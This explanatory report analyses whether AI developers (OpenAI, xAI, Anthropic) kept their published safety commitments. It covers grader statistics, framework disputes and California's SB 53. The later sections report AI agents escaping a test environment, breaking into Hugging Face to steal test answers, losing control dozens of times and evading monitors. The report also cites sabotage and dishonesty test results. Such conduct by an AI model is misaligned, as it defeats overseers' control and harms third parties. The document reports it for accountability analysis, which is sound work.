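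Rhodes and Singer estimated the grader's influence by having models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI grade the same replies. Changing the grader moved one tested model's overall score by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but barely changed the ranking of the models. GPT-4o often broke the firmest rules according to all three graders, but its violation rate in the regraded sample ranged from 22.5% with Google's grader to 42.5% with OpenAI's, with Anthropic's at 35%.

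Graders that agree could be making the same mistake, so people have to label some replies to check them. Guo and Wolfe wrote sample replies for each prompt, had people label them as compliant or not, and checked whether the grader reached the same verdict using their scoring guide. Rhodes and Singer had one expert check 60 of their extracted rules. The rules were mostly faithful to the source but tended to omit qualifications, which made models look worse than they were.

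Grader errors matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose Larch's model breaks a rule in 2% of its replies. The grader catches 80% of the bad replies but also wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It will report this failure rate:

(0.02 × 0.80) + (0.98 × 0.05) = 0.016 + 0.049 = 6.5%

That is more than three times the true rate, and three quarters of the flagged replies are fine. If Larch knows both error rates from human checks, it can work backwards:

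true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (0.065 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 2%

The correction relies on good estimates of the grader's errors. If the false alarm rate were 6% instead of 5%, the same report would imply a true rate of about 0.7%. When failures are this rare, it is usually safer for people to read all the flagged replies and a sample of the others, in case the grader missed something.

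### What 300 clean trials can prove

Now suppose that Larch's grader never errs and that the model passes all 300 trials. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. With a failure rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A clean run would therefore be surprising if the failure rate were above about 1%, but not if it were 0.5%. The upper limit on the failure rate is thus about 1% at 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials.

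A 1% failure rate could mean 10,000 bad replies in a million conversations. Some developers claim far lower rates. In the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies in typical conversations would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about one violation in 2,100 replies. A model with that failure rate would complete 300 trials without a violation 87% of the time. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take about 6,400 trials without a violation.

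The calculation also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the conversations of interest. If Larch writes 300 prompts itself and finds no failures, the result supports a conclusion only about prompts like those, which may be easier or harder than what customers ask. OpenAI reports tests on both selected and representative conversations. It chose the selected conversations because earlier models handled them badly, and it warns that the error rates on them do not represent normal traffic. The harassment estimate comes from the representative test, which replays a broadly representative set of real conversations with the new model.

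A tester usually learns less from repeating a prompt than from trying a new one. If Larch's 300 trials consist of 60 prompts with five replies each, and the model nearly always treats a given prompt the same way, the trials provide little more information than 60 different prompts tried once each. The upper limit is then close to 5%.

This calculation does not apply to attackers, because they don't choose prompts at random. They look for one that works, then reuse and share it. Even without improving, an attacker with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. Supporting a claim that a model resists attack requires testers who actively try to break it, and a record of how long they tried and what access they had.

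### When a bad reply breaks a promise

In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked about subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They also sent 60 prompts repeatedly and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. OpenAI did not directly address the findings, but said it was still refining how ChatGPT could "identify and respond appropriately in sensitive situations".

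The test doesn't measure how often teenagers receive harmful replies, because the researchers chose the prompts and reused them. The 53% figure also depends on the group's own judgement of harm, which may be stricter than OpenAI's rules. But it is far too high to dismiss as a rare lapse, and it would count heavily against any claim that the protections work reliably.

Whether such replies breach a commitment depends on what the developer promised. If OpenAI had promised that ChatGPT would never give minors harmful advice about self-harm, one confirmed reply would break that promise, however unusual the prompt. If it had promised reasonable efforts to prevent such advice, one reply would be only weak evidence of a breach. One reply also can't show that a developer has exceeded a maximum rate, such as xAI's limit on lying, but a checker can test that kind of promise with a large enough sample.

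Behaviour rules complicate this comparison because they are often addressed to the model. A developer can give the absolute instruction "The assistant must not" without guaranteeing that the model will always obey it. Guo and Wolfe call the Model Spec a "north star" and say that OpenAI keeps working to bring its systems closer to it. On that description, GPT-4o's 28% failure rate on OpenAI's own test does not by itself show that OpenAI broke a promise. It would be evidence of a broken promise if OpenAI had advertised the model as following the rules consistently, or had stopped trying to improve it.

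Judging a developer's effort requires evidence about the processes it followed, which GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes from evidence about how models behave. In a public account of what went wrong with its sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, that the company had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy, and that it had launched the update because other results looked good. Outsiders could have measured the sycophancy by prompting the model, but they would not have learned that OpenAI's testers had noticed a problem before the release.

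## What happens when a developer and its critics read the same rule differently?

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Within a week, the Midas Project accused the company of breaking its own safety framework, and OpenAI replied that the group was misreading it. Both sides relied on the same table row, and more testing of the model could not settle what that row required.

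### GPT-5.3-Codex: when does hacking ability trigger the rule?

One table row in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers models that reach the High threshold in cybersecurity. Its last column lists the safeguards OpenAI requires for these models, including safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning protection against a model that deceives or sabotages the company while its own staff use it widely. This entry has no further condition, but the neighbouring column, which explains the risk, does. OpenAI warns there that a model able to get past its monitoring could undermine all the company's other protections "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". This is roughly the ability to carry out something like a whole cyberattack without human direction.

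OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three of its hacking tests. In one test, the model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor. OpenAI added protections against misuse by customers. For internal use, it had software that reviewed the model's work afterward, but it conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal risks.

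The Midas Project argued that the High rating had triggered the misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, who had read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, came to the same conclusion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from April 2025, gave the same interpretation before the dispute began, describing cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. The description is short and could easily leave out a condition, so it is only modest support for the critics.

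OpenAI said in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs together with long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, "based on proxy evaluations" and the judgement of internal experts.

Other parts of the framework help a little. A separate table covers abilities that OpenAI was still studying, including long-range autonomy. The listed response is to require a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High in any category. Read literally, this would require a report for every High model, autonomous or not. It makes more sense as a rule for models that have already shown long-range autonomy, because the biology row doesn't require misalignment safeguards. But this reading makes OpenAI's account of the cybersecurity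 row harder to accept. If autonomous models already needed a misalignment report in every category, OpenAI had little reason to mention misalignment again under cybersecurity, unless the requirement applied there without autonomy. OpenAI might reply that it mentioned misalignment again only to add the point about internal deployment.

An appendix gives OpenAI more support. It lists several ways to show that misalignment safeguards are good enough, including showing that the model can't act autonomously. So even on the critics' reading, OpenAI could have complied by proving that the model lacked this ability, as it says it believed. The main difference is that on OpenAI's reading the requirement doesn't apply until someone finds long-range autonomy, while on the critics' reading it applies at once and OpenAI has to show that the autonomy is absent.

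OpenAI could not show this firmly. It admitted in the card that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a public benchmark. The other evidence in the card is mixed:

- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis.
- Irregular, a security firm, gave the model multi-stage attack scenarios that required planning, and it solved none of them.
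- Apollo Research told the model to sabotage AI research in short tasks. It scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely on a model's inability.

OpenAI has therefore not shown that it kept its commitment on either reading. If the rule depends on autonomy, the company lacked a good test of whether the rule applied, and if it does not, the company lacked a good test of whether it had complied. On the critics' reading, OpenAI may also have plainly breached its commitment, because the framework has it compile its safeguards into a report before its advisers judge them, and the card suggests that no such report covered internal use.

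Drafts of the 2025 framework would be the best evidence of what OpenAI meant. The records of its Safety Advisory Group, which oversees the framework, might also show whether anyone had discussed the autonomy condition before this model. The requirement concerns large-scale internal deployment, so it may have applied before the public release. A checker would therefore also need to know when wide internal use began, which the card does not state.

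The argument resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that two newer models had escaped a locked-down test environment and then broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models reportedly operated on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked, "where are the safeguards now". Nolan's article includes no reply from OpenAI on that point.

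In August, OpenAI described monitoring of every agentic use of Astra, including during training, that could trigger a review and interrupt risky activity. This is a much stronger safeguard than reviewing work afterwards, but we can infer little from it about what OpenAI had meant in April 2025 or what GPT-5.3-Codex could do. In February, the company had promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it was preparing a new version.

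### Grok Code Fast 1: does a limit on lying cover a coding model?

xAI's rule contains a number, which leaves less room for interpretation. Under xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, the criterion for "system deployment" is a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". The test gives a model 1,000 questions in situations that put pressure on it to lie. It separately establishes what the model believes, then counts how often the model explicitly contradicts those beliefs. The rule has no exception for coding models.

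xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated six days later and gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI ran this test on the final release version, so there is no question here of whether it tested a different model from the one it sold. The company suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, since it had taught the model to answer everything except requests with a clear intent to do something prohibited.

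AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices, pointed out the mismatch. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs it, told The Information that xAI was violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly". That is a little unfair, because xAI published the figure itself, although the card didn't mention the limit. Gallagher adds that a coding model is a poor candidate for an exception, because the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own than when it chats.

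Gallagher also describes xAI as arguing that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. In the card, xAI argued more narrowly that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns", because it intended the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. Earlier in the card, however, xAI acknowledged that people could use it as a general chat model, and gave this as the reason for running nearly all of its usual safety tests. The argument about intended use may show that the risk was low, but it doesn't show that the rule excluded this model.

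xAI had a better defence available in its framework. In the section on deployment decisions, xAI wrote that for some types of release the expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. A coding tool could be such a release. But the company's example was a limited release to trusted parties, whereas Grok Code Fast 1 went to ordinary users through partner companies and to businesses through xAI's own service. The card also doesn't mention weighing benefits against the MASK result. A dated record showing that someone at xAI had done this before the release would make the defence plausible. Without one, the release breached the commitment.

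The coding explanation would not cover another xAI model, Grok 4 Fast, which is general-purpose. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in its model catalogue, gives a dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. Microsoft lists enabling reasoning as a way to reduce dishonesty, which suggests that customers could also run the model with reasoning off. If so, xAI had deployed a second system above its limit, unless it meant the limit to apply only to the better setting, though the framework does not mention settings.

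Gallagher gives 49% as the honesty rate of Grok 4.1 Thinking, which would mean that the model lied 51% of the time and broke the rule. But xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) shows that 49% is the dishonesty rate. The version that answers without reasoning lied 46% of the time, and the older Grok 4 lied 43% of the time. Both versions of Grok 4.1 therefore complied with the rule, although they lied more often than Grok 4.

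The margin for Grok 4.1 Thinking was small. If the 1,000 questions were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% range for its rate would be about 46% to 52%:

0.49 ± 1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.49 ± 0.03

xAI promised a score on MASK, and 49% satisfies that promise, even though a checker can't be confident that the model lies less than half the time under this kind of pressure. To be fair to xAI, a checker who reads the promise literally and counts 71.9% as a failure must also accept 49% as a narrow pass.

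xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, reports results on a modified version of MASK. The 50% limit was still in force, but xAI had written it for MASK without mentioning modifications. To compare a new score with the old limit, a checker would need to know what xAI had changed, or have results for one model on both versions.

### Claude Opus 4: does an old promise survive a new policy?

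Anthropic and its critics largely agree about what the company's 2023 policy meant but disagree about whether it still mattered in 2025. In that first policy, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". ASL-3 was then the next level of risk, and ASL-4 the one after it. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a full definition meant capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations" to show when a model was nearing them. Anthropic was to have both ready before it trained an ASL-3 model.

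In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which it called "precautionary and provisional" because it had not established that the model needed them but could not clearly rule it out. It also said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections. The policy then in force contained high-level capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests. One critic concluded in an article that Anthropic had released a risky model without meeting its own requirement, and asked what a commitment means if a company can go back on it without public scrutiny.

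A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Anthropic had revised it in October 2024, and the levels now referred to increasingly strict sets of safeguards. The company no longer promised to define the next level in advance. The spokesperson also pointed to the past versions on Anthropic's website. The main version history there did not mention that the old promise had been dropped, but a redline linked on the same page did discuss it, and the author updated the article to make this clear. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, because changes need the board's approval. A commenter on the article added that Anthropic had replaced the old promise with a promise to revisit its thresholds when it reached a new level.

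The release was probably consistent with the policy's May 2025 text, but it was inconsistent with the 2023 text because the warning tests were missing. The material change came in October 2024, about seven months before the release, and Anthropic had published it, though not prominently.

The date Anthropic began training Opus 4 could change this. The promise fell due before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model, so if training began before October 2024, the old text would have applied at the time. But since Anthropic was not sure even at release that the model belonged at ASL-3, it could fairly answer that it could not have known this before training. The company's training records would give the date. A more practical question is how Anthropic ruled out ASL-4, and its system card for Opus 4 would help answer that. Ruling out ASL-4 requires something to measure the model against. If Anthropic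 had good tests for this, the missing definition mattered less than the article suggests, even if nobody had called those tests "warning sign evaluations".

### Five ways to choose between readings

Five considerations help to decide between competing readings. The table shows which side each one favours in the three disputes.

| Consideration | GPT-5.3-Codex | Grok Code Fast 1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
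| Plain wording | Critics, fairly clearly | Critics, very clearly | Critics on the 2023 text, Anthropic on the 2025 text |
| Stated purpose | OpenAI | Mostly critics | Divided |
| Earlier practice | Neither | Critics | Anthropic |
| Timing of the clarification or change | Critics | Critics | Anthropic |
| Ambiguity counts against the author | Critics | Critics | Little effect |

The plain meaning of a rule should come first, because the public had only the wording to go on. The plain meaning is what a careful reader would take from the whole document, including the parts that neither side quotes. It doesn't always favour critics. A model can meet OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber ability, the level above High, by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. After the Hugging Face break-in, Johnston thought a plain reading put OpenAI's models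 at Critical, but he acknowledged that the flaws they had exploited might not be severe enough to meet that wording. Critics who hold OpenAI to the exact words of its safeguards column have to read this threshold just as literally.

A rule's purpose is most useful for interpreting it when the wording allows two readings. For example, OpenAI's column on risk describes the danger partly in terms of autonomy, and a safeguard would achieve little if that danger were absent. Purpose is much less useful when the rule sets a numerical limit. If xAI could disregard a score of 71.9% because the model was for coding, it is hard to see what score the limit would have ruled out.

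xAI's critics don't think much of the limit either. AI Lab Watch's post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. That may well be right, but it is an argument for replacing the rule. xAI had published the rule less than a week before it dated the card, and presumably knew that a coding model was coming, so it could have written an exception into the framework.

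A company's earlier practice shows how it understood its rule when little depended on the interpretation. There was no earlier practice for GPT-5.3-Codex, because no previous launch had reached High in cybersecurity. But OpenAI had already treated several models as High in biology, and its internal reports on those would show whether it had ever read the separate autonomy row literally. xAI tested its coding model for dishonesty on the grounds that people might chat with it, which counts against the view that the limit was never relevant. Anthropic had been revising its policy through a published process since before Opus 4, so a reader in 2025 had reason to check for a newer version. Practice can mislead, though, because a company that has broken a rule several times could cite those breaches as evidence of what the rule means.

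### What a clarification on release day can prove

OpenAI published its explanation of the disputed row on the day it released the model. The explanation does little to show whether OpenAI had always intended the autonomy condition or had just realized it could not meet its own rule in time, because a company in either position might well have published it then.

Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that OpenAI had intended the condition all along and that it had not. Suppose also that a company which had intended it would publish such a note at launch 80% of the time, while a company which had not would do so 60% of the time, because it needs an explanation for releasing the model. The note then raises the probability of original intent from 50% to only 57%:

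(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.57

If the company had published the note a year earlier, when none of its models was close to the threshold, it would have had little reason to add the condition unless it had already intended it. If only 10% of companies that had not intended the condition would have added it then, the same calculation gives an 89% chance that this company had intended it.

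The explanation may still be true. People often discover that a rule is unclear when they first apply it, and this was the first launch to which the row applied. The framework had also included the words "in conjunction with" for nearly ten months, so OpenAI did not invent the link with autonomy for this release. That earlier wording is better evidence of its intent than the note is.

Even a sincere intention does not settle what OpenAI had promised, because outsiders could not see what its staff had in mind in April 2025. If a company means one thing and publishes another, its staff may have acted in good faith and still broken the commitment the public received. Critics can show that the release did not match the published words without evidence of what the staff intended, but they need that evidence to accuse the company of dishonesty.

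### Who should pay for unclear wording?

Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. There is a good case for treating safety commitments the same way, because only the developer chooses the words, knows which models are coming and can publish a correction. If ambiguity always helped the developer, vague promises would be the safest to make. The Midas Project similarly argued that even if OpenAI's rule was unclear, the company should have clarified it before the release.

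The principle can be taken too far. A developer that publishes a detailed table with separate columns for risks and safeguards gives critics more to quote than one that promises "appropriate measures". If every inconsistency between two columns counted as a breach, companies would publish less detail. When a rule is ambiguous, it seems fairer to require the developer to produce evidence than to find a breach. OpenAI would then have to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. If it failed to, the commitment would be "not shown" to be met, which is a milder finding than a breach. xAI would gain very little, since its rule was clear and only its exception was vague. The principle hardly affects Anthropic, whose dispute is more about a replaced promise than an unclear one.

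Both OpenAI and Anthropic have applied a stricter safety level to their models as a precaution, without proof that the models had reached it. If critics treat such a rating as an admission that the model is dangerous, companies will have a reason to wait for proof. But a developer that chooses the stricter level should accept all the duties that come with it. OpenAI wrote that treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High meant "activating the associated safeguards", so readers could reasonably expect all the safeguards for that level.

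A developer that finds an ambiguity shortly before a launch can follow the stricter reading until it publishes a correction. For OpenAI, this would have meant writing a safeguards report on internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex that set out its evidence about autonomy. If the evidence was too weak, OpenAI could have limited how widely its staff used the model, since the disputed safeguards applied only to large-scale internal deployment. It might still have been able to release the model to customers on the same day.

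## When is a developer legally bound by its own safety policy?

A company that publishes a safety policy normally has no legal duty to follow it. When Google, xAI and Anthropic faced the accusations described above in 2025, they mainly risked their credibility. A legislature can change this by requiring companies to follow the policies they publish, as California has done since January 2026. Even without such a law, a company can be liable for describing its safety practices falsely.

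### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, puts most of its duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| Duty of a large developer | Deadline | What the law leaves open |
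|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework on ten listed topics, and comply with it | Continuous, with a review at least once a year | How demanding the framework is |
| Publish any materially changed framework, with a justification | Within 30 days | Whether the company must list each change |
| Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model | Before or at deployment | How detailed the report is, and when the tests took place |
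| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework | Continuous | When a false statement was still reasonable and in good faith, which excuses it |

The release report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping control. A promise about the dieting advice a chatbot gives teenagers would therefore usually fall outside the law.

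The law closes two of the gaps that made Gemini 2.5 Pro hard to judge. It sets a deadline for the report and defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, whatever the developer calls the launch. The only exception is access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, which would hardly cover an "experimental" model open to all free users. If the law had applied in March 2025 and the model was large enough, Google would probably have breached it on the day it released the model. But a report could still have met the law's requirements without giving test dates, so readers would not have known whether Google assessed the risks before release.

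The 30-day rule on revisions also allows a developer to release a model before publishing a change to its framework. Larch raised its threshold on 10 March and released its model on 20 March. If Larch were a large developer, it could wait until 9 April, almost three weeks after the release, to publish the change and its reasons. Larch might then argue that it had complied with its revised framework on release day, although the public could see only the old one. The law is unclear on whether an unpublished revision counts.

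Still, the rule requires developers to explain changes to their frameworks. xAI gave no apparent reason for dropping its limit on lying in June 2026. If that policy was xAI's framework under the law and the company was large enough for the rule to apply, it had to publish a justification within a month.

A large developer that breaks any of these duties, including the duty to follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller companies, although those that train a model above the computing threshold must also publish a basic report and avoid misleading statements.

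Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog such as the Midas Project can only complain and hope the attorney general acts. Employees who assess or manage the most serious risks have somewhat more power, because they can report violations to the attorney general and sue an employer that retaliates. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator could later ask for it.

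### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act will not take effect until 1 January 2027. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) judged California's new law, SB 53, weaker on both safety and liability than the New York bill as it then stood. But when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, she had agreed with legislators to make it more like SB 53, so it too relies mainly on publishing and reporting.

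The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that describes one way to meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

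| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
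| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | European Commission, through its AI Office |

Signatories to the Code must keep a changelog that describes how and why they changed their framework, with a version number and date. This is a little stricter than California's requirement of a justification, because signatories must also describe the change itself. However, they send the full framework and its updates to the AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only where publishing helps to deal with the risks. The AI Office may therefore know exactly what changed when the public does not.

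The AI Office can also demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and seek access to its source code. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, far more than California's maximum. But the fine is for breaking the Act, so a signatory that departs from the Code could still argue that it had met the Act's requirements in another way.

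### One company, two safety policies

OpenAI and Anthropic have each responded to these laws by writing a second policy. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California's law. The document is also the public summary of its European framework. OpenAI has kept its older Preparedness Framework as well. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

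A company can have good reasons to keep a voluntary safety policy separate from the one it writes for the regulator. The legal definitions depend on computing power and a fixed number of deaths, and its safety team may prefer to think about risk in other terms. The company may also be more willing to try an ambitious rule if a mistake in it won't lead to a fine. The drawback is that most readers don't know which document is legally binding, and the voluntary one is usually better known.

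A commitment can gain or lose legal force when a company moves it between documents. Anthropic moved its promises on security audits from its Responsible Scaling Policy to its compliance document, and the earlier study of revisions grouped this change with removals and weakenings. But the move may have made those promises legally stronger, if the new wording was as firm as the old.

The separation may also be less complete than the companies would like. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Preparedness Framework fits that description. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes that the two policies "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment. An attorney general could argue that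 the Preparedness Framework is therefore binding too. OpenAI could answer that the law requires "a" framework and that it has named one. OpenAI's reading seems more natural, but it might not prevail.

Whatever a court decided about that, the ban on misleading statements applies to anything a large developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI said it had followed the Preparedness Framework when it knew it had not, it could not defend itself by arguing that the policy was voluntary.

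This matters for the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which relied on the Preparedness Framework. Three months later, in May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, which omits the disputed requirement for safeguards against misalignment. If the same dispute arose over a model released today, the critics would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework was legally binding.

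### The missing risk tiers

In its second complaint, from September 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. The group said OpenAI had released the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning the risk tiers described in its newer policy, the Frontier Governance Framework. If each release counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

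Forlini reports that the system cards for these models don't mention the tiers and have no sections matching the framework's four risk categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had rated the models under the Preparedness Framework instead. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law, and told her that it publicly shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. Neither answer shows whether it had assigned the tiers internally.

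According to Forlini, OpenAI promises in its framework to assign a tier from one to three in every category, with different safeguards for each tier. OpenAI's wording is weaker. The company says it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers", and that in deciding whether a risk is acceptable, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI defines no tiers for harmful manipulation because, it says, its approach to that risk is exploratory. The tables for the other three categories describe what a model can do at each tier and give examples, but they don't list the safeguards OpenAI will apply.

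OpenAI also promises to publish details of its assessments at launch, in a system card or elsewhere, but it does not expressly promise to publish a tier number. Someone who had only this document and the system cards would struggle to find a breach.

The California law strengthens the complaint because it requires OpenAI to publish summaries of the assessments it conducted under the framework and their results. If OpenAI reviewed a model's tiers before release, it apparently should have summarised the outcome, and if it didn't, it appears to have skipped a step in its own framework. OpenAI's best defence is the phrase "where appropriate and practicable", but it would need to explain why assigning tiers was impracticable for three releases in a row.

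The omission matters more in some categories than in others. For cyber, publishing the tier number would have added little. The description of a tier 3 model closely matches the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, so anyone who knew that OpenAI had rated Astra Critical could work out its probable cyber tier.

For loss of control, a tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. At tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI found that Astra could evade its monitors when testers pushed it to. That finding is clearly relevant, and the company could argue that it is the required summary under another heading. But it doesn't show whether OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at tier 1, 2 or 3, and a reader can't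 work that out from the cyber rating.

OpenAI has not publicly shown that it followed its framework on loss of control. It is plausible that the company broke the law, but to prove it, the attorney general would need OpenAI's internal risk assessments, and a court would have to decide how much a "summary" must contain.

### What California's attorney general has done

Attorney General Rob Bonta has not publicly acted on either of the Midas Project's complaints. He has sued OpenAI, but over something else.

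Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported in February that California Attorney General Bonta was setting up an AI accountability programme while investigating sexual images made with xAI's Grok. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September as part of a formal investigation into the July break-in at Hugging Face. His office said it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law.

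Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation.

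No court has tested these allegations yet. OpenAI had conceded, in an account of the incident quoted by KQED, that it needed to strengthen "monitoring during internal testing". This concession supports the claim that its monitoring fell short, but does not show that its earlier assurances were misleading when it made them.

A voluntary policy can matter in court even if no law requires the company to follow it. In the suit, Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". In a consumer-protection case, the policy can help show what the company told people, and the company's conduct can help show that the statement was misleading. Similarly, investors may have a claim under securities law if a company misled them about something important to their decision. A promise to test a model carefully may be too vague for either kind of case, but a false claim that the tests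 had already happened would be much easier to challenge.

Consumer-protection law also covers conduct that SB 53 may not. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. Under one part of the law's definition of a reportable incident, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another part covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour and requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

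The suit does not prevent Bonta from also enforcing SB 53, since the legislature left other legal remedies intact. California's unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices as well as deceptive ones, so a breach of SB 53 might support part of the existing case. But the complaint's introduction concerns the security of OpenAI's testing and mentions neither the missing tiers nor GPT-5.3-Codex. His office may be looking at those issues privately, and his silence so far does not mean he has found that OpenAI complied.

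In August, 15 state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve its records of the break-in and suggesting that it may have violated consumer-protection law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Like Bonta's suit, the letter concerned the break-in, not the watchdog's complaints. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports of an investigation into OpenAI and other developers by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency.

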